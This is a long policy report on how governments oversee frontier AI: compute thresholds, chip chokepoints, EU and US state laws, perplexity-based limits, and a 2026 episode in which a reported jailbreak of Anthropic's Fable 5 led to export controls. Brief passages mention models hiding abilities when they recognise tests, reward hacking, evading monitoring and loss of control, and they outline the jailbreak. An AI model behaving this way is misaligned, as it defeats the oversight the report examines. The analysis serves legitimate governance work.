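# Government control of frontier AI development: oversight, monitoring and limits on computing power

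## How frontier AI is built and where governments can intervene

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Few companies can afford this work, which uses tens of thousands of specialised chips or more for months, in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Governments have begun to intervene, and proposals for going further range from a duty to report large projects to a treaty that would confine them to a few inspected sites. Almost all of these measures depend on the physical resources used in development: chips, data centres and electricity.

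People who want tighter control worry about misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that someone uses a capable model to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen or write malware that spreads across the internet. Loss of control means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend and they can no longer correct it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the main case for governing AI through its hardware. They point out that loss of control could happen before a model is released, since a model used only inside a company may have easier access to private code and even to its own weights.

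Opponents answer that controls would have serious drawbacks. Barriers to trade in chips and models could slow the improvements AI may bring to health care, energy supply and productivity. Licences can shield established firms from competitors, and officials or companies can abuse the power to decide who may use large computers. Supporters of the hardware approach concede much of this. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that intrusive measures could entrench authoritarian regimes. They also call it "healthy" to suspect the paper of bias, because several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which builds frontier models.

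### From chips to model weights

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. The weights are useless before training. In a training run, computers process enormous amounts of data through the model, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Developers then refine the model with further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to make successful behavior more likely. Running the finished model is called inference.

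Developers measure the computing power, or compute, used in a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. AI chips are designed to perform vast numbers of these operations in parallel. Chips are often compared with the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. During training the chips must constantly exchange results, so operators link them with fast cables into a cluster, usually inside one data centre.

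Training a model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the model (inference) takes about two per weight for each token it reads or writes. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP). An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, some fifty billion times less. A single copy still needs several chips, perhaps a few dozen according to Sastry and colleagues, because a large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory.

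A company serving millions of customers must run many copies of a model. Amazon's cloud business estimated that inference, the running of trained models, made up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload. But running one copy takes only the weights and a modest rack of machines. The weights are a file that a thief can steal. A developer can also publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on the use of AI are not enough, because regulators would have to find every copy of a model, whereas they have a fair chance of noticing the training run that produced it.

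### A training run in numbers

To estimate how conspicuous a frontier training run is, suppose it uses 10^26 FLOP, a figure American rules have used to trigger legal duties, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That rate is reasonable for an H100 in a large cluster, where chips spend part of their time waiting for one another.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
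- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so 29,000 chips need about 37 megawatts. Networking equipment brings the total to roughly 40 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American households use. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the chips alone would cost close to $1 billion.

These numbers resemble those reported for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

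A developer who wanted to avoid notice could use fewer chips for longer. With 2,900 chips, the same run would take 1,000 days, and the developer would fall far behind the frontier in that time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held, the largest runs would grow roughly eightyfold before the slow run finished.

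By late 2026, a training run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer exceptional. The largest publicly known run, for Grok 4, used about five times as much computation. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers alone. If the whole site could work on a single job, it would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in two days. The largest site has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024.

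### Why compute suits regulation

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, because governments can detect it, measure it and restrict access to it.

Large computing clusters are detectable because they need so much land and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will use as much electricity as the population of Seattle, cover more land than 450 football pitches and cost $32 billion. Epoch AI tracks 99 such sites worldwide using satellite images and building permits, without any legal power to demand information. The method also works in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines satellite images of a site in Inner Mongolia, including its cooling equipment, with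 company disclosures and data on chips, and estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. By the arithmetic above, that is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

A determined government could hide a data centre from overhead imagery by building it underground or inside a factory, though at extra cost. Imagery also can't show whether a data centre is being used for training, inference or other work such as weather simulation. Finding that out requires information from the operator or special monitoring technology.

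Access to computing power can be restricted because a chip is in one place at a time and whoever holds it can unplug it. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips that AI developers use, can refuse a customer. Ideas and files can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, because anyone could copy it once it was public.

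Compute can also be measured. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so a law can set a numerical limit. A company's talent is much harder to measure, and a government that tried to ration it would soon come into conflict with civil liberties.

### The chip supply chain

Several stages of AI chip production have only a few firms, and one stage has a single firm. The three properties would help less if hundreds of firms made these chips.

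Chip design is the least concentrated stage. Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most of the rest. Google's share is sizable. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

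Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. They send their designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its plants are in Taiwan.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that feeds it data. Three companies supply nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts their shares in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK Hynix, 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for Micron. Memory has become another chokepoint. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, and memory is its most serious shortage. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic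 memory supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The chip supply chain is most concentrated at ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not appear quickly.

A government with influence over a few of these firms can therefore affect who trains frontier models anywhere. But this leverage belongs mostly to the United States and a handful of its partners, and countries that import chips have reason to resent it. It may be temporary, since China is investing heavily to escape it.

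### Where the argument weakens

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, so a model that needs a giant cluster today may need a small one in a few years. Heim and colleagues reply that the same improvements also help the largest developers, so the most capable models will still come from the few organisations with the most hardware, as long as more compute keeps producing more ability. That answer works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but it does little about a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, because more people can reach that level every year. Specialised models are already a problem because they can be highly capable with relatively little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, a thousandth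 of the example above.

Recent evidence also suggests that the size of a training run is an imperfect guide to the model's quality. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the disclosure, also relays Kaplan's point that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's abilities without any improvement in the underlying text predictor. So a regulator who looks only for the biggest runs could miss some of the best models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which would make the company itself much harder to miss. A company's total compute seems a better guide to whether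 it is at the frontier than the size of any one run.

The distance between machines also matters less than it used to. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights on machines spread across continents, using methods that need little communication. One project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. Models of that size are far from the frontier, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training. If they can, Ansari warns, frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade.

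Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used perhaps 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15 percent. More than half was used by other organizations or for other work. Controls on every AI chip would therefore burden many people who have nothing to do with frontier models, which is why Heim and colleagues want small-scale computing to be exempt.

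### Four tasks and a question of timing

A government that wants to control frontier AI has to *identify* the strongest systems, who makes them and where they are built. It has to *monitor* those developers, including their training runs, safety tests and internal use of unreleased models. If it wants to *confine* development to a few sites, it must control where chips go and keep model weights from leaking. It must also be able to *enforce* its rules by stopping a forbidden project and punishing whoever ran it.

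Success at one task does not guarantee the others. Counting chips helps to identify developers and, with control over sales, to restrict them, but it reveals little about what a model can do or how its makers treat it. To learn that, someone has to look inside the company. A regulator also needs both good information and the legal authority to act on it, such as the power to close a data centre, and it may have one without the other.

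Most regulation works after the event, through penalties and compensation. Heim and colleagues argue that rules in advance are justified where the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate, as in a catastrophe. A common claim is that governments rarely regulate a technology until it has hurt people. Comparing dates can test this claim. A government acted *before harm* if it adopted its rule before the technology had done serious damage of the kind the rule addresses, and *after harm* otherwise. A rule that follows an alarming test result or a contained accident still counts as *before harm*, because these are warnings. Timing matters for frontier AI because model weights are so easy to copy. Once a dangerous model has leaked, a government can punish the people responsible but cannot recall the copies.

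## Computing thresholds in European and American law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute to identify the strongest AI models. A developer whose training run passes a compute threshold takes on extra legal duties. Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips reserved and the planned running time, while nobody can calculate in advance what the finished model will be able to do.

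### The European Union's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform many different tasks. Article 51 classifies such a model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to establish, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

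On the assumptions used earlier for an H100, 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 chips running for 100 days. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply that its training used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, if each of its older chips sustained 10^14 operations per second. So when EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, it was close to the computation used to train the best model then on sale. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as well as the main training run.

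A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It bases this decision on the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. Under an annex to the Act, a model is presumed to have wide reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

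All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though some of these rules are relaxed for open-weight models. The documentation must include the training compute, and the Commission's AI Office can demand to see it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports based on the severity of the incident.

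The AI Office can request information, evaluate a model and ask for access to its source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $600 million. These powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to show how strictly the Commission will use its powers.

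### The American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, setting the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times higher than the European one. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. A company that trained or planned to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its plans, its security measures, who held the weights and how the model had performed in simulated attacks. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP.

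The order also required owners to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second or more, if its machines were in one data centre and linked by fast cables. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision then usual for training, so the rule applied to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. The European and state laws have no equivalent rule. Their regulators learn about models from developers and have no register of the clusters that could train them.

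None of this gave the government power to stop a project. The order also rested on the president's authority alone, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring regular reports but had not completed it.

### California, New York and Illinois

The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill calls this a very light-touch approach based on transparency.

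A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must follow the framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of frontier models. A smaller company that meets only the compute test must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model. Both must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is a small amount for a company that spends billions on chips.

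California's legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. It raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and excluded models below the compute threshold. It also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. Instead, a state department will recommend changes each year, which the legislature need not adopt. Lawmakers knew that the definition might become outdated. They included a finding in the statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

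Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, close to California's law, and it now uses the same two tests. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by the news site The Paypers. CSIS notes that New York's law lacks California's whistleblower protections.

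Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats all three laws as variations on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but only the Illinois law requires independent audits. Large frontier developers must have one every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

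California has since moved some way towards audits. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI companies, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). On November 18 the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to influence rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

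Lawmakers adopted all these measures before a frontier model had caused harm on the scale that California's law describes. The measures mainly help governments identify developers and, to a lesser extent, monitor them. None of them confines training to particular places. The EU has much stronger enforcement powers, at least on paper, because it can take a model off the market.

### Which duties reach a model below 10^26

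Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is awkward for the American laws because some of those models advanced the frontier, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a further statement by McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). California's definition includes it too, so the models can't be under the threshold merely because Anthropic counts compute differently.

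Applying the legal definitions to a single model gives the following result.

| Training compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | Release report and incident reports; framework and internal-risk summaries if the developer is large |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | Basic duties and systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
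| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties if the Commission designates it | No duties for this model |

The lower limit of 10^23 comes from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Under these guidelines, exceeding the limit is a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if the model can also generate text, speech, images or video.

Under California's SB 53, a developer with one model above 10^26 and ten below it is a frontier developer. It must publish a framework, but the framework, release reports and incident reports need only cover the larger model. If one of the ten smaller models escaped its controls, SB 53 would not require the company to report it. A developer with no model above 10^26 would have no duties under this law, whatever its revenue. New York's law has the same gap because it uses the same definition. Executive Order 14110 would also have had this gap for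 models, though it would still have required a report on a large enough computing cluster.

McCandlish said that reliance on 10^26 had left the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. McCandlish calls that outcome reasonable. A company deserves some credit for supporting a rule that would burden it more than its rivals, although Anthropic already has systemic-risk duties in Europe for any model it sells there above 10^25.

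AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and California's SB 53 does not require them to publish it. Outsiders overestimated Anthropic's training compute until the company corrected them. California therefore depends on each developer to work out whether the law applies to it, while the EU's AI Office can demand the figure.

### How quickly a threshold erodes

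A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers keep buying more compute, so more ordinary models cross it. Algorithms also improve, so models below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. A revenue test deals with much of the first problem by excusing small companies, but it doesn't address the second.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their method places models that took different tests on one scale of ability. Epoch AI explains the next step: it combines the trend in ability with data on training compute, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better software. If the sixfold rate holds, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today falls as follows:

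- after one year, 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP
- after two years, 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- after three years, 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

After two years, the training run that needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days needs about 800. Those chips would cost under $30 million at the H100's release price and draw about one megawatt. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, a regulator would have to halve it about every four and a half months. Anthropic's proposed cut to 10^25 operations would offset about 15 months of this decline in required computing power.

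The rate is uncertain, and it describes benchmark scores rather than danger. At half the pace, threefold a year, the figure after two years is still 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. But McCandlish expects the pace to increase as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家. For the same reason, a proposed treaty on AI training sets its limits far below those in current law.

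On LessWrong, an online forum, backslashN argues that there is a more serious consequence. If frontier models need so little compute, agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters may already have missed dangerous projects on smaller ones. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models still took more than 10^26 operations. That seems the right question, though answering it would only show how much time is left.

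Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute for inference. The last needs no extra training, since a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that works this way. None of the threshold rules that Ansari reviews, including the EU's and Biden's, imposes a duty on inference. Inference compute would be harder to count than training compute, because one model answers millions of requests from different customers, and checking those requests would intrude on the customers'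 privacy.

The EU can keep its computing threshold current more easily than California, which needs a new statute to change its own. The European Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and the AI Act requires the Commission to take algorithmic improvements into account.

### Company size

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate companies based on something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. The duties would cover everything a company does with AI, including its unreleased models, its security and its use of AI to do research. Banking law is similar, since supervisors examine the whole bank as well as its individual loans.

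This would close the gap in SB 53. A company that spends as much on compute as Anthropic would be covered even if it divided the spending among many models or split the work into many small runs. Small companies, universities and hobbyists would know without any calculation that the rules did not apply to them.

SB 53 uses revenue, which reflects a company's sales more than its research. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, and a developer that gives its model weights away may have very little. Both would meet a test based on research spending. Regulators applying that test would have to decide which of a large technology company's costs count as AI research, but accountants have long experience drawing such distinctions.

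Both kinds of size test miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. California's legislators left this case for later, and at the sixfold rate, building such a model gets easier every year. Lawmakers could therefore combine Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger with a compute threshold, setting a low threshold for large companies and a separate rule for small developers of specialised models, like the rule for biological models in Biden's order.

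### Tested abilities

If the concern is what a model can do, the obvious approach is to test it. The AI Act already makes capability the formal criterion and treats training compute only as evidence of it. A rule based on testing would cover a capable model trained with little compute and exempt a weak one trained with a lot.

Tests come late, because even when a developer tests a partly trained model, the weights already exist, someone can steal them, and the company may already be using them. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that the tests researchers gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 had little left to measure by the time of GPT-4. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently or hide what it can do.

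A law based on tests still needs an easy way to decide who must take them. Even critics of compute thresholds see a use for them here. Ansari reads the research as accepting thresholds as a pre-screen, followed by tests and post-release monitoring.

### The perplexity yardstick

Pachocki's essay, published in November 2026, proposes another measure, based on how well a model predicts text. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a passage. Perplexity measures its average error on passages it has not seen. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. With the natural logarithm, which is normally used, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37 percent (e^−0.99), and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

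OpenAI measured these numbers itself, on its internal code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but cannot say which ones. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

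Better pretraining algorithms lower a model's loss even when compute stays the same, so a threshold based on pretraining loss would account for much of the progress that makes compute thresholds less reliable. A loss threshold can also be set before anyone knows what abilities will appear at that level. Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, so the limit can be set before a training run begins.

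Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. Microsoft showed that it can be done when it measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, dividing the text into tokens the same way, and got 0.819. But thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this required OpenAI's permission, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access a special case. Suleyman suggested measuring error per byte of text instead, which removes the problem with tokens, but companies would still need common test data that none of them had trained on.

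The larger objection concerns what happens after pretraining. Loss is "an excellent research tool", writes Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家 gives the figures:

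| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, a much stronger model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph although they are nearly three years apart.

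Pachocki concedes that the measure leaves out progress after pretraining, and the proposal calls for other measurements alongside it. Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the loss once it had legal or commercial consequences. A limit on pretraining alone could push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing what its makers want.

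Kaplan would combine benchmark scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and a developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor. A legislature could write a benchmark score or a waiting period into a statute fairly easily. Testing for evasion and measuring research speed require access to unreleased models and internal records, which outsiders can get only if the company agrees or the law compels it.

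## US government review of new models before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a voluntary review of new models. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide. The government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model before. It lifted the restrictions after 18 days.

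### The voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company thought a general release was too dangerous. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Anthropic instead gave the model to 12 American companies, and then to about 40 more, under a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

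Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. Newsday quotes him as saying that the text might endanger America's lead over China. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave officials 30 days with a new model instead of 90, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), an interview with American lawyers.

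The text of Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Federal agencies write classified tests of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
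2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition.
3. If so, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together select trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

The order covers models based on their tested hacking ability rather than compute, so a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. It also does not limit what a company does with a model internally before release. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly.

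The procedure is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warns that the review could miss important models if big developers decline to take part, the definition is narrow or 30 days is too short. Agencies had until August 1 to write the tests and the framework. Anthropic released its next models a week after the signing, almost two months before that deadline.

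### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

Anthropic's relations with the government were already poor. It was fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It had also given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecoms company's access when the government asked, according to a source close to the company. But the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came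 out, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

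On Friday morning officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

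### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration never published its evidence. Its fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises him as saying that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or pull the model.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same code and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every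 model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence against the claim that Amazon had unlocked something special, because anyone with the report could repeat them. But they come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who told Axios that the response was out of proportion to the report, had also received the report from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Misreporting this would have been risky for Anthropic while it was negotiating with the same department.

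Officials and Anthropic also disagree about what happened before the launch. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the new executive order (*They screwed us*, 2026), while Anthropic said it had explicit government approval to release Fable 5. The officials' complaint is hard to reconcile with the order, which was voluntary and had no procedure yet.

The deeper disagreement is about how much a safeguard has to withstand. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no current model has such guardrails, and Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling products over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases. It has since proposed a severity score for jailbreaks based on four questions: how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little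 skill it needs, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's method would score low on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right. A method that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities with a single prompt would score high on the first three.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but talks ended on Tuesday without agreement. On June 18, four members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which evaluations supported the decision, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn.

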